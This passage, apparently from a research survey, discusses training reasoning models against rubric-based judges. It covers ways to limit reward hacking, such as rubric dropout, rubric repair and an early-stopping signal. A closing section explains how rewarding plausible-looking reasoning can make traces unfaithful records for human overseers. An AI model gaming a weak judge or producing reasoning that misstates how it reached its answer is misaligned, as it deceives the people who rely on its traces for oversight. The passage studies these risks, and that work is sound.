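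Developers can also make the target harder to learn. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step and scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. When a stronger judge graded the policy on new kinds of questions, dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. TraceLift could similarly leave out one or two of its five dimensions at each step, although its overall score would still include all of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the rubric before training begins.

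Another option is to stop training early, which requires some warning that quality is no longer improving. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge's score kept rising until about the end of training, so it gave no such warning. They found a signal that doesn't require repeated grading by outside judges. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at about the time that real quality stopped improving. Whether the method works for reasoning traces is an open question.

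### Reasoning as a record for human overseers

People sometimes read a model's reasoning to check how it reached a decision, and rewarding how that reasoning reads may make it a less reliable record. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises the concern that a policy rewarded for plausible reasoning learns to produce it whether or not it matches the computation behind the answer. Appearance alone should earn little in methods that also reward usefulness or correctness, such as TraceLift, where a trace must help the executor, and *ReCode*, where it must come with a working program. This reasonably answers the charge of rewarding empty text but only partly answers the concern about oversight, because a trace can be sound and useful to another model and still not describe how the policy reached its own conclusion.
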